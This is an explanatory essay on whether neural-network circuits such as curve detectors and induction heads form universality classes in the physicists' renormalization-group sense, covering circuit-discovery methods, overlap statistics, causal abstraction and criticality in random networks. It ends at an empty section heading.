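# Universality classes in neural circuits: scale invariance and cross-task generalisation as evidence for shared structure

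## Circuits, the universality hypothesis and universality classes in physics

An artificial neural network is a long series of simple arithmetic steps whose settings, called weights, are learned from examples rather than chosen by a designer. A network can therefore do its task well without anyone knowing how. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out by looking inside trained networks for circuits, which are small groups of parts that together do a recognisable job. Many of them suspect that the same circuits form in networks with different initial random weights, designs or training data. This idea is called the universality hypothesis.

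In physics, universality is an older and more exact idea. Close to certain phase transitions, materials that are very different at the atomic level follow the same laws, with the same numerical exponents. Physicists sort such materials into universality classes and use a theory called the renormalization group (RG) to explain why the classes exist. Some interpretability researchers have borrowed the physicists' term for circuits. The universality hypothesis for circuits and universality in physics involve rather different claims, and whether the borrowed term is more than a metaphor depends on what those claims are.

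### What a circuit is

Most later work starts from the definition of a circuit in *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay mostly about the image classifier InceptionV1. *Zoom In* treats a network as a graph whose nodes are features and whose edges are the weights that link features in one layer to features in the next. A feature is a single neuron, or a weighted combination of neurons in one layer, that responds to some property of the input, such as a curve or a floppy ear. A circuit is a subgraph, meaning a handful of features and the weights between them.

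Their clearest case is the curve detector, a neuron that responds to a curved line of a particular radius and orientation. It takes most of its input from simpler curve detectors and line detectors in earlier layers. When the weights from a simpler curve detector of the same orientation are laid out on a small grid, the positive ones trace the shape of the curve. Simpler detectors of the opposite orientation inhibit the neuron. So the neuron adds up evidence for a short tangent at each point along an arc. Olah and colleagues tested this explanation by setting the weights by hand to follow the same pattern, and the artificial detectors behaved much like the originals.

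The field then moved on to language models, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recount in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research. A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Nearly all such models are transformers, which alternate between attention heads and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). Attention heads carry information from earlier positions in the text to later ones, while MLPs process the information at each position separately.

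The best-known circuit in a transformer is the induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies whatever followed it. Suppose the text so far is "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs", and suppose the model splits the surname into "Durs" and "ley". The right continuation is "ley", and the model can get there without ever having met the name in training. Two attention heads in different layers do the work:

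1. A head in an earlier layer copies information from each token to the position after it. The position that holds the first "ley" now also carries a record that "Durs" came just before.
2. A head in a later layer, working at the final "Durs", compares the current token with these records. The record at "ley" matches, so the head's attention falls on that position.
3. The second head copies the token it has landed on into the prediction, which makes "ley" more likely to come next.

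Strictly, the induction head is the second head, though people often use the name for the pair. A model with only one layer of attention cannot contain this circuit, because the second head needs the output of the first. The rule also works for any pair of tokens. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) used this in their formal definition in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. They feed the model a random sequence of tokens, repeat the sequence, and count a head as an induction head if it attends to the token that followed the current token last time (prefix matching) and its output raises the probability of that token (copying).

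Olsson and colleagues define induction heads by their behaviour because analysing the weights becomes much harder in large models with MLPs. This is a fair reason, but it means that heads in two models can both meet the definition while their weights differ. The account of the curve detector, by contrast, also covered its weights. Induction heads appear in language models of many sizes, but how much similarity between circuits this implies depends on whether the definition covers only behaviour or also the weights.

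### How researchers find a circuit

Researchers find most circuits with a workflow that Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) described in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. In one of their examples, GPT-2 Small, an early and much-studied OpenAI language model, completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a two-digit number above 17. The researcher first defines the behaviour with a set of such prompts and a score, which here is the probability the model gives to numbers above 17 minus the probability it gives to the rest. The researcher then chooses which units of the model to treat as nodes in a graph. The nodes may be whole attention heads and MLPs, or single neurons, or there may be a separate node for every position in the text. Finally, the researcher runs a long series of experiments to remove every part the behaviour doesn't need.

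Most of those experiments use activation patching. The researcher prepares a second, corrupted set of prompts that don't call for the behaviour (for the war example, prompts whose year ends in 01, so that nearly any ending is larger), runs the model on them and stores the activity of every component. The researcher then runs the model on the original prompt, but replaces one component's activity with the stored value. If the score falls sharply, the behaviour depends on that component, and if it barely changes, the component is a candidate for removal. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) notes that the technique has had several names, including interchange intervention and causal tracing.

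Patching is one of a family of interventions called ablations, which remove or overwrite a component's activity to see what depends on it. Some researchers replace the activity with zeros, and others use the component's average over many prompts. One objection to both methods is that they can put the network into a state that no real input would produce, so the damage may be due more to the unusual state than to the loss of the component. When Olsson and colleagues ablated induction heads in small models, the models became much worse at using earlier text to predict later text, which is good causal evidence that the heads contribute to this ability. For large models, their evidence was mainly correlational.

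The search takes weeks by hand. ACDC, an algorithm by Conmy and colleagues, automates it by pruning edges, starting at the output and working back towards the input. At each edge it substitutes the corrupted activity and measures how much further this moves the pruned model's predictions from the full model's. If the increase stays below a threshold, ACDC deletes the edge permanently. On the war-dates task it kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. Faster methods followed, including edge attribution patching, which estimates the importance of all edges at once from two forward passes and one backward pass. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), these estimates agree only modestly with real patching (R² of about 0.27 on one task), yet the method recovers known circuits better than ACDC does, because pruning depends only on how the edges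 are ranked. A third approach learns a mask over all edges by gradient descent, and researchers have run it on a model with 13 billion parameters.

Engineers also prune networks to make them smaller or faster. Circuit discovery instead aims to keep the parts that the full model uses for a task, and most of the experiments make the model run slower.

The circuit that each of these methods returns depends on the researcher's choices. A higher threshold gives a smaller circuit. In one case, Conmy and colleagues found that the order in which ACDC visited the edges changed the result. On two tiny transformers with known algorithms, ACDC did badly when it replaced activity with corrupted activity, but perfectly when it used zeros. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* points out that researchers nonetheless tend to report a circuit as one fixed object. Anyone who compares circuits from two models has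 to hold these choices constant, or differences between the circuits may come from the method.

Another difficulty is that single neurons are often poor units of analysis. For example, one neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. A common explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by representing each feature with its own overlapping combination of neurons. To separate these features, researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to rewrite a layer's activity as a sum of a few active features from a learned dictionary that is larger than the number of neurons. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) describes the aim as recovering the features that superposition has mixed together. These features can then replace neurons as the nodes of a circuit. SAEs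 have worked on models with billions of parameters since about 2024, but Barez and colleagues list the instability of SAE features across random seeds as a failure mode. This complicates research on universality, because part of any difference between two networks may come from the SAEs.

### The universality hypothesis

Olah and colleagues proposed universality as the last of three claims that they called speculative: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." Their evidence was that four well-known image classifiers of different design (AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50) all contained curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors. The latter are neurons that respond to fine texture on one side of a boundary and smooth texture on the other. A couple of such low-level features also formed in networks trained on photographs of places instead of the usual ImageNet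 photographs. Olah and colleagues called this evidence anecdotal and left open whether early visual features are typical or a special case.

They also described what better evidence would require. Earlier researchers had shown that neurons in different networks can have highly correlated activity, but a fur detector and a dog-body detector would also correlate strongly, even though they are different features. To make a convincing case, researchers would have to characterise a feature properly and find it in many networks, then do this over several layers and show that the same pattern of weights connects the features each time.

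Research strategy depends a good deal on how far the universality hypothesis holds. If it holds in its strongest sense, researchers could compile the "periodic table of visual features" that Olah and colleagues imagined and use it for every new model. If it is mostly false, they would have to concentrate on a few socially important models and hope that these stop changing every year. If it is partly true, some lessons would carry over between models and others would not.

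*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) divides the universality hypothesis into a strong and a weak form. Strong universality is the claim that the same features and circuits arise in all models trained in similar ways. Weak universality is the claim that common principles underlie the solutions, but each model implements them in features and circuits that are to some extent arbitrary. The paper's experiments on small networks that learned the multiplication tables of mathematical groups supported the weak form and counted against the strong one. Bereska and Gavves adopted the same division and specified that the random seed, training settings and architecture may vary under the weak form.

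The 2020 claim covers both models and tasks, while the two later versions cover only models trained on similar tasks. A circuit that recurs in ten networks trained on the same data would therefore support the later versions but would not test the original claim about tasks. Recurrence across tasks is the more demanding and more interesting idea, since networks trained on the same data might resemble each other simply because they share that data.

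Weak universality is hard to refute because any two networks that solve the same problem share some principle if described abstractly enough, even if only that they both solve the problem. To give the claim content, researchers would have to say in advance which differences between networks do not matter and why, much as physicists did for physical systems half a century ago.

### Universality classes in physics

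When a liquid is heated in a sealed vessel with its own vapour, the liquid becomes less dense and the vapour denser, until the difference between them vanishes at a critical temperature. Heating a magnet whose atomic magnetic moments can point only up or down along one axis shrinks its magnetisation, which also vanishes at a critical temperature. The two critical temperatures depend on the substances and are unrelated. But close to its own critical temperature, each quantity falls as a power of the remaining distance in temperature, and the exponent, β, is about 0.326 in both cases. Halving that distance reduces both the density difference and the magnetisation by about a fifth.

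Such a power is called a critical exponent. Other critical exponents describe the heat capacity, the response to an external field and so on, and fluids and one-axis magnets share them all. The exponents depend on a few general properties, such as the number of spatial dimensions, the directions in which the magnetic moments can point and the range of the forces. For example, β is exactly 1/8 in a two-dimensional one-axis magnet and about 0.37 in a three-dimensional magnet whose moments can point in any direction. Chemical composition and the detailed arrangement of the atoms do not affect the exponents.

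The RG explains this by tracking how the description of a system changes as one looks at it more and more coarsely. In a simple model, the magnet is a grid of arrows, each pointing up or down, with forces between neighbours. Each step of the procedure starts with coarse-graining, which divides the grid into blocks and replaces each block with a single arrow, for instance one pointing in the majority direction. Rescaling then shrinks the grid until the blocks are as close together as the original arrows were. The result is again a grid of arrows, but the forces between them have generally changed.

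Repeating the step moves the system through the space of all possible sets of forces. At some points in that space, called fixed points, coarse-graining and rescaling give back the same description. A system at a fixed point is scale-invariant, meaning that it looks statistically the same at every magnification. Any small departure from a fixed point can be split into components along separate directions, and the step multiplies each component by a constant factor. Physicists call a direction relevant if its factor is greater than one, so that the component grows, and irrelevant if its factor is less than one, so that the component dies away.

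Nearly every detail of a real material lies along irrelevant directions. Fluids and one-axis magnets have only two relevant directions. One is the distance from the critical temperature, and the other is the external field for a magnet or, roughly, the pressure for a fluid. Tuning both to their critical values eliminates the differences that would grow under repeated coarse-graining, and the coarse-graining itself removes the remaining details. A universality class is the set of all systems that reach the same fixed point in this way.

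The same picture explains the exponents. Let t be the distance from the critical temperature and ξ the correlation length, roughly the distance over which one part of the material influences another. A step with blocks b units wide divides ξ by b, because distances are now measured in blocks. The same step multiplies t by a power of b, written b^y, so ξ(t) = b · ξ(b^y · t). Choosing b so that b^y · t equals 1 gives ξ ∝ t^(−1/y). Since y describes how fast a departure grows near the fixed point, every system that flows to that fixed point has the same y and the same exponent 1/y. For three-dimensional fluids and one-axis magnets, y is about 1.59 and the exponent about 0.63.

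### A worked example: adding random numbers in pairs

Calculating y for a three-dimensional magnet is hard, but a much simpler case requires only school algebra and leads to the central limit theorem of probability. *Renormalization-group perspective on spontaneous stochasticity* (2026) notes that the RG version of the theorem is well known among physicists, and *Symmetry and Generalisation in Neural Approximations of Renormalisation Transformations* (Ashworth, Liò and Caso, 2025) sets it out compactly.

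We start with many independent random numbers drawn from one distribution with mean zero. We group them in pairs and replace each pair by its sum, which is the coarse-graining. We then divide each sum by √2, which is the rescaling, and repeat both steps with the new numbers.

Cumulants make it easier to follow how this changes the shape of the distribution. The n-th cumulant of a random number x is the n-th derivative, with respect to s at s = 0, of the logarithm of the average of e^(sx). The first cumulant is the mean and the second is the variance. If the variance is 1, the third is the skewness, which measures lopsidedness, and the fourth is the excess kurtosis, which compares the weight of the tails with that of a Gaussian (the bell curve). For a Gaussian, all cumulants beyond the second are zero.

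When x₁ and x₂ are independent, the average of e^(s(x₁+x₂)) is the product of the two separate averages. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, so cumulants add, and the sum of a pair has twice the n-th cumulant of a single number. Division by √2 multiplies the n-th cumulant by (1/√2)^n, or 2^(−n/2). Together:

new n-th cumulant = 2^(1−n/2) × old n-th cumulant

For n = 2 the factor is 1, so the variance doesn't change. The factor is 0.71 for n = 3 and 0.5 for n = 4, and it keeps falling as n grows. For n = 1 it is 1.41, which has no effect only because the mean was already zero.

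A fair coin toss scored as +1 or −1 has variance 1, skewness 0 and excess kurtosis −2. After one step the possible values are −√2, 0 and √2, with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The average fourth power is now 2, compared with 3 for a Gaussian of variance 1, so the excess kurtosis is −1, which matches the formula. The next step brings it to −0.5. A very different starting point is the waiting time for a random event such as a radioactive decay, measured in units of its average and with the average subtracted. Its distribution is continuous and very lopsided, with skewness 2 and excess kurtosis 6.

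| Steps | Original numbers in each sum | Coin: excess kurtosis | Waiting time: skewness | Waiting time: excess kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −2 | 2 | 6 |
| 1 | 2 | −1 | 1.41 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | −0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 16 | −0.125 | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| 10 | 1,024 | −0.002 | 0.06 | 0.006 |

After ten steps, the two distributions are hard to tell apart from each other or from a Gaussian. All the RG terms have counterparts here. The Gaussians with mean zero are the fixed points, one for each value of the variance. The mean is a relevant direction, and setting it to zero corresponds to tuning the temperature of a magnet. The variance is marginal, meaning that it neither grows nor shrinks. Everything else about the starting distribution is irrelevant, and *Multiscale Structure in Eco-Evolutionary Dynamics* (2015) uses that term for the higher cumulants in the same coin example. The coin and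 the waiting time belong to one class although they differ in almost every respect.

The cumulant argument assumes that all the cumulants exist, but the theorem requires only mean zero and finite variance for a starting distribution to approach the Gaussian of the same variance. The finite-variance condition does exclude some distributions. Giovanni Jona-Lasinio's *Renormalization Group and Probability Theory* discusses other distributions that are fixed points of repeated addition, all of which have infinite variance. One is the Cauchy distribution, for which the sum of a pair must be divided by 2, not √2, to recover the original shape. These are, in effect, other universality classes with other exponents. The theorem does not require full independence, and *Directed Paths in Random Media* gives a condition under which weakly dependent numbers still lead to a Gaussian.

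Strongly dependent variables behave differently. *Law without law or "just" limit theorems?* (2018) analyses a model magnet in which the variance of the rescaled block sums diverges at the critical temperature, because correlations then extend across blocks of every size. The sums need a different rescaling, and their limiting distribution is not Gaussian. The same is true of fluids and magnets at their critical points, which is why their exponents are much harder to obtain than the factors in the table.

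### Resemblance and explanation

The universality hypothesis is less specific than even this simple example. Curve detectors form in four image classifiers and induction heads in many language models, and the hypothesis is that more cases like these will follow. It does not explain which differences between networks cease to matter, and it gives no number that a measurement could contradict. The pairing rule explains which differences disappear, and it predicts that sums of sixteen coins, suitably rescaled, will have an excess kurtosis of −0.125. Similarly, the theory of critical points predicts a β of about 0.326 for a fluid that nobody has yet measured. An older theory predicted 1/2 and lost support because measurements contradicted predictions of this kind.

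Strong universality is the claim that the same features, joined by the same weights, recur across networks. Members of a universality class, by contrast, may have entirely different parts, as fluids and magnets do, and their similarity appears only after coarse-graining. A set of networks could therefore form a class in the physicists' sense without sharing a single circuit, and finding another curve detector is not, by itself, evidence for a class.

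Weak universality comes closer to universality in physics, since it expects the details to vary while something more general stays fixed. The networks studied by Chughtai and colleagues fit that description because they all used the same general algorithm but differed in the mathematical components they used to run it. Calling those differences irrelevant in the technical sense would require a definite coarse-graining step for circuits and a demonstration that the differences shrink under it. It is far from obvious that such a step exists for trained networks.

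## What would show that circuits form a universality class

Suppose a researcher did find a coarse-graining step for circuits and announced that twenty of them formed a universality class. To meet the standard that physicists apply to fluids and magnets, the researcher would have to supply five things:

1. A space of systems, meaning everything the claim could apply to, including systems that turn out not to belong. For magnets it is every possible set of forces between the arrows. For circuits it might be every setting of the weights in some architecture.
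2. A coarse-graining map that turns each system into a coarser one in the same space. If the result were a different kind of object, nobody could apply the map a second time.
3. A fixed point that the members approach.
4. A short list of properties that decide membership, such as the range of the forces and the number of spatial dimensions in the case of magnets.
5. A measured quantity that agrees across the members and that somebody predicted in advance.

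Predicting the exponents before measuring them matters most, because with enough measurements some pair of numbers will always agree. In physics, such predictions are possible because a material's universality class determines its exponents, as *The Fate of Ernst Ising and the Fate of his Model* (2017) explains.

Agreement in practice is good but not perfect. *Improved high-temperature expansion and critical equation of state of three-dimensional Ising-like systems* lists experiments that gave a β of 0.324 for a liquid and its vapour and 0.327 for a mixture of two fluids, each with an uncertainty of 0.002. Another liquid-vapour experiment gave 0.341, which is too far off for the stated errors to explain. Still, all three values are much closer to each other than to 1/8, the value for two-dimensional one-axis magnets. It would be unfair to demand closer agreement from circuits, but a claim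 that they form a universality class does need some comparable gap between members and non-members.

A map can also make systems agree by discarding too much information. Well above the critical temperature, repeated coarse-graining takes every magnet to a fixed point where each arrow is independent of its neighbours, so the agreement is real but not very informative. Replacing each network with its score on a task would have the same effect on circuits, making all networks with the same score identical.

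### Three meanings of scale

Researchers use "scale" for at least three things when they write about circuits, and only one of them is close to what physicists mean.

The analysis scale, or resolution, is the size of the units a researcher uses to describe a circuit. Moving from neurons to attention heads changes only the description of the network. This is a sort of coarse-graining, but there are only a few levels and each consists of a different kind of object, so it is unclear what repeating the same step would mean.

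A model with 2.8 billion parameters and one with 160 million are separate networks from separate training runs, so the smaller one is not a coarse-grained version of the larger. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) accordingly treats a network's width as a control parameter, more like the temperature of a magnet than the block size used in coarse-graining.

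"Scale" can also mean the number of steps in a repeated procedure. The main example is iterative magnitude pruning, which deletes a network's smallest weights, retrains the remaining ones, and repeats. *Universality of Winning Tickets* (Redman, Chen and colleagues, 2021) treats each round as one RG step and looks for directions in the space of weights that grow or shrink from round to round. Each round produces another network, so the step can be repeated as often as desired. This is the closest of the three to physics, although deleting a weight is not obviously the same as summarising it.

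"Scale-invariant circuit" could therefore mean either a circuit that forms in both small and large models, or an overlap between two circuits that stays the same whether we count heads or neurons. Both would be worth knowing about, but they don't involve a fixed point.

### Four kinds of sameness

"The same circuit" is just as ambiguous. It may mean that two circuits consist of the same components, for instance that the same attention head belongs to the circuits for two tasks. This meaning applies directly only within one network. The order of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so the fifth head in the third layer of one network need not correspond to the fifth head in the third layer of another. To count shared components across networks, researchers must first match them in some other way.

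Two circuits may also have the same function under transfer, meaning that a circuit found for one task still works on another. Redman and colleagues describe the usual test for pruned networks, in which researchers find a subnetwork for each of two tasks, A and B, then apply A's subnetwork to task B and check whether it does about as well as B's own. On Redman and colleagues' theory, models with the same relevant directions should be able to exchange subnetworks, so a failed transfer counts against a common class. A successful transfer is only consistent with a common class, because models with different relevant directions may also be able to exchange subnetworks.

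Two circuits use the same algorithm if they go through the same intermediate steps, even if different components carry them out. Two systems may also have the same exponents, as fluids and magnets do.

Two systems can be the same in one of these four ways without being the same in the others. Fluids and magnets can share critical exponents with no components in common, and one attention head could belong to two circuits and do unrelated jobs in them. So evidence for one kind of sameness isn't necessarily evidence for another. Of the four, only shared exponents are what physicists normally call universality.

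### Overlap and its chance baseline

Researchers often compare the components of two circuits using the Jaccard overlap, the number of components the circuits share divided by the number that belong to at least one of them. It is 0 when the circuits share no components and 1 when they have exactly the same components.

Some overlap arises by chance. Take a network with 1,000 components and two circuits that each contain 100 of them, chosen at random. A given component has a 1 in 10 chance of belonging to each circuit and so a 1 in 100 chance of belonging to both. On average the circuits share 10 components, and 100 + 100 − 10 = 190 belong to at least one. The expected overlap is about 10/190, or 0.05. More generally, if each circuit contains a fraction p of the network:

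expected overlap ≈ p² / (2p − p²) = p / (2 − p)

This baseline rises quickly with the size of the circuits, from 0.33 when each contains half of the network to 0.82 when each contains 90%. An overlap of 0.3 is therefore nearly six times chance for circuits that each contain 10% of the network, but slightly below chance for circuits that each contain 50%. When circuits differ in size, the overlap can also understate how much they share. If a circuit of 20 components lies wholly inside one of 100, the overlap is only 0.2.

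Researchers can also estimate the baseline from their own data with a permutation test, which repeatedly reshuffles the items between groups and recalculates the overlap. In *What, Where, and How*, Wilam (2026) found an overlap of 0.535 among the neurons for nine related keywords in a language model for code, compared with 0.112 from a permutation test.

### Causal abstraction: when a network runs an algorithm

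Saying precisely when two circuits run the same algorithm is harder. The main formal account is causal abstraction, which *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) develops as a foundation for interpretability. It starts from a high-level model, which has a handful of variables and simple rules for how each depends on others. An alignment then assigns each variable a separate group of neurons and a rule for translating the group's activity into the variable's value. Some neurons may belong to no group.

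Geiger and colleagues use a task called hierarchical equality as their worked example. The input is two pairs of shapes, and the right answer is True if both pairs match or if neither does. An obvious algorithm uses one variable per pair to store whether that pair matches, and answers True if the two variables are equal. Geiger and colleagues built a small network by hand to carry out this algorithm, with four neurons in the first hidden layer for each variable.

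The test of an alignment is the interchange intervention, which swaps the value of a variable between two inputs:

1. Take triangle, triangle, triangle, square as the base input. The first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the answer is False.
2. Take square, pentagon, triangle, triangle as the source input. Now only the second pair matches, and the answer is again False.
3. Run the network on the base input, but overwrite the four neurons for the first pair with their activity from the source input.
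4. Make the same swap in the algorithm. Neither pair now counts as a match, so the algorithm answers True.

If the network also answers True, that is good evidence for the alignment, because neither input produces True by itself. Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of such swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same answer. According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), the realistic aim for large language models is approximate abstraction, where some swaps fail. The swap inside the network is ordinary activation patching, and causal abstraction adds a high-level model to predict what each patch should do.

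Causal abstraction resembles coarse-graining. Geiger and colleagues show that every alignment breaks down into three operations: dropping the leftover neurons, merging each remaining group into one variable, and merging the many possible values of that variable into a few, such as True and False. But causal abstraction has no fixed rule to repeat, so a researcher who abstracts an algorithm further has to choose a new alignment each time. Showing that two networks share an algorithm therefore doesn't show that they approach a fixed point, and it gives no exponent to look for in a third network.

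A more serious problem is that the test can become too easy to pass. A network may spread a variable over many overlapping neurons, so researchers usually transform a layer's activity before looking for the variable. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if this transformation can be arbitrarily complicated, any network can be perfectly aligned with any algorithm. The proof makes only mild assumptions, roughly that different inputs lead to different activity in the hidden layers and that hidden activity can still produce every output. The transformation can then do the computation that the researcher hoped to find in the network.

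Sutter and colleagues also showed this in practice with indirect object identification, a task in which a language model must complete sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to" with "Mary". Their alignments reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on models with random weights, which cannot do the task.

Most researchers avoid this by allowing only linear transformations, such as rotations, but they disagree about how much this restriction misses. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model that represents a causal variable non-linearly, although small networks trained to repeat sequences do. Sutter and colleagues think there is already strong evidence that networks encode some concepts non-linearly. If so, linear maps will miss some of the algorithms a network implements,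 and more flexible maps will produce false matches. In the same experiments, the transformation needed for a perfect match became simpler as training went on, so researchers might partly solve this problem by reporting how complex their map was and running the same test on an untrained network.

Even a sound alignment doesn't single out one algorithm, since a circuit can fit several algorithms and an algorithm can fit several circuits. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, avoid this problem by testing whether two models share an algorithm without identifying it. They make variants of each model by altering components outside its circuit, which should leave the algorithm unchanged. They then check whether a variant's internal activity is closer to that of another variant of the same model than to that of a variant of the other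 model. The score is 0 if it always is, and 1 if it is only half the time, as one would expect from models with the same algorithm.

Sun and Toneva first tried this on 600 small transformers that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Sun and Toneva had written the models' algorithms, four based on sorting and two on counting, so they knew which ones the models used. The average score was 0.43 within the sorting group and 0.01 between sorting and counting, so the method detects real differences. On indirect object identification, they compared GPT-2 models with Pythia, a family of open language models. The average score was 0.73 within GPT-2, 0.92 within Pythia, and 0.13 between the two families. This fits earlier findings that the families use different circuits for the task. But the models within each family also have similar designs and training text, which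 could make their internal activity alike even if they use different algorithms.

### Reuse, recurrence and rival explanations

The original universality hypothesis covered both models and tasks, as does the definition in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024). But reuse across tasks and recurrence across models are different kinds of evidence.

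When two tasks in one network use the same attention heads, their circuits overlap and therefore share weights. This reuse may reveal a lot about how that network is organised, but it comes from a single training run, and another random start might have led to separate heads for the two tasks. Models fine-tuned from a common ancestor have the same problem, since they inherit most of their weights from it. Separately trained networks start from independent weights, so a circuit that forms in twenty of them is unlikely to be an accident of the starting weights.

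A researcher who finds similar circuits therefore has at least four explanations to rule out before turning to universality:

- Shared weights. The remedy is to train the networks separately, from different random weights.
- Shared architecture. Attention makes it easy to copy an earlier token, so transformers may all arrive at similar copying circuits. Researchers can vary the design, and can check that untrained networks of the same design fail the test.
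- Shared data. Two models may have similar circuits because they learned from the same text, and training them on different text would reveal this.
- A generic component that every task needs, such as one that keeps track of position in the text. Circuits for unrelated tasks provide the comparison here.

Generic components can inflate the Jaccard overlap. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 components in the earlier example belong to every circuit, and each circuit adds 50 others at random. Two circuits then share about 53 components out of 147, an overlap of 0.36, which is nearly seven times the baseline of 0.05 although the two tasks have nothing specific in common.

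Explanations based on shared architecture or data can be compatible with universality. Fluids and three-dimensional magnets have the same number of spatial dimensions, and this doesn't undermine the universality of their common exponents. Dimension helps define a universality class because the exponents change with it. Architecture might play the same role for circuits. To show that it does, researchers would have to find which changes of architecture alter the shared behaviour and which don't.

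Showing that circuits form a universality class requires experiments that change one thing at a time. Wilam took a step towards this by testing each of two code models on both Python and Rust. A pattern that is the same for both languages within each model but differs between the models comes from the models. Wilam acknowledges, however, that two models are too few to tell whether the training data, the architecture or the initial weights are responsible.

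The table below assumes that each test succeeds.

| Test | What success would establish | What would remain open |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard overlap of two tasks' circuits in one network, well above chance | The tasks use some of the same components | Whether the components are generic, and whether they do the same job in both tasks |
| Transfer of a circuit from task A to task B | The circuit is good enough for both tasks | Whether the tasks share relevant directions |
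| Interchange interventions with a simple map that fails on untrained networks | The network behaves like the proposed algorithm | Whether another algorithm fits equally well |
| Recurrence across networks with different random starting weights | The circuit does not depend on one training run | Shared data and shared architecture |
| Recurrence across different data and architectures as well | Neither explains the similarity | Which differences are irrelevant, and why |
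| Repeated coarse-graining under which differences between circuits shrink | The circuits approach a common fixed point | Whether the map has simply erased everything of interest |
| An exponent predicted in advance and then measured in new networks, with a different value in non-members | Membership of a class in the physicists' sense | How far the class extends |

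## Theory: universality classes derived for random networks and learning curves

Researchers have derived universality classes, in a sense close to the physicists', for two aspects of artificial networks that are simple enough to calculate. One is how signals travel through a wide, untrained network with random weights. The other is the learning curve, or how a network's error falls with longer training or more data.

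### Signals in a random network

In a fully connected network, each neuron computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and adds a constant called the bias. The result is the neuron's preactivation. The neuron then applies a fixed nonlinear function, the activation function, to get its output. Common choices are tanh, an S-shaped curve that levels off at −1 and 1, and ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. Swish and GELU are smooth curves that resemble ReLU.

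Before training, the weights and biases are random numbers. In a very wide layer each preactivation is a sum of many random terms, so its distribution is close to a Gaussian with mean zero, for the same reason as in the example of the summed coins. Only the variance K is left to track, and it follows a recursion from layer to layer:

K in the next layer = C_W · g(K) + C_b

Here g(K) is the average squared output of a neuron whose preactivation has variance K. C_b is the variance of the biases, and C_W is the number of neurons in a layer times the variance of the weights.

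ReLU removes the negative half of the distribution, so g(K) = K/2, and without biases each layer multiplies the variance by C_W/2. If C_W is 1.8, only about 0.5% of the original variance is left after 50 layers. If C_W is 2.2, the variance grows about 117-fold. Both outcomes make a deep network hard to train, partly because the error signals that travel backwards during training also shrink or grow exponentially. At C_W = 2 the variance stays constant, and a network on this boundary between vanishing and exploding signals has a critical initialisation.

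Roberts, Yaida and Hanin sorted activation functions into universality classes by their behaviour at this boundary in *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021). A compact version of the scheme appears in Lesser and Chowdhury (2026), in *Competing nonlinearities, criticality, and order-to-chaos transition in deep networks*. Set the biases to zero and choose C_W so that a very small variance neither grows nor shrinks to first order. The recursion then becomes

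K in the next layer = K + a₁K² + smaller terms

and the class depends on a₁:

- For ReLU, a₁ and all the smaller terms are zero, so a signal of any size keeps its variance.
- For tanh, a₁ is −2, and for the sine function it is −1. The variance shrinks towards zero, but slowly. Its inverse 1/K rises by about 2 per layer for tanh and 1 for sine, so after many layers K is roughly 1/(2 × depth) or 1/depth.
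- For Swish, a₁ is +3/4, so a small variance grows. Swish and GELU networks can still be critical, but at some particular variance above zero.

Tanh and sine share a power of depth but not the constant in front of it, much as fluids and magnets share exponents but not critical temperatures. The recursion also has one of the properties that a coarse-graining map needs. It can be repeated, because each step averages over the neurons of one layer and gives the same kind of description of the next. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* accordingly treats the recursion as an RG-like flow of effective couplings. However, each step of the recursion moves to a different part of the network, whereas each round of coarse-graining describes the same magnet at a coarser scale.

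### Mixing two activation functions

Because tanh and Swish have opposite signs of a₁, Lesser and Chowdhury asked whether a network could pass continuously from one class to the other. In their networks, each neuron permanently receives Swish with probability p and tanh otherwise. In a very wide layer, g(K) is then the weighted average of the two separate functions. Its K² term has coefficient 3/16 for Swish and −2 for tanh, and the two contributions cancel when

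p × 3/16 = (1 − p) × 2

which gives p = 32/35, or about 0.91. At that mixture, a network made entirely of smooth functions should keep its variance constant, as a ReLU network does.

In simulations with 500 neurons per layer, 20 layers and an input variance of 1, Lesser and Chowdhury found constant variance at p ≈ 0.83. The value of 0.91 assumes very small inputs. Their first correction for larger inputs correctly lowers p, but to about 0.60, which is far too low, so they rely on it only for the direction of the shift. They found that the critical mixture moved back towards 0.91 as the inputs shrank.

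They also plotted the final variance against p for networks of several depths. The curves coincided when the horizontal axis was the distance from the critical mixture multiplied by the depth, which corresponds to a critical exponent of 1. This is expected because a₁ crosses zero linearly as p changes.

Lesser and Chowdhury then trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits and items of clothing. Intermediate mixtures of tanh and Swish did better on test images than either function alone, and the best mixture was close to the critical one. This suggests that criticality helps, but the networks had only two hidden layers. Lesser and Chowdhury themselves say that small departures from criticality accumulate with depth and that shallow networks gain little from exact tuning. The advantage might come from something else, such as the variety of activation functions.

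### Finite width and avalanches

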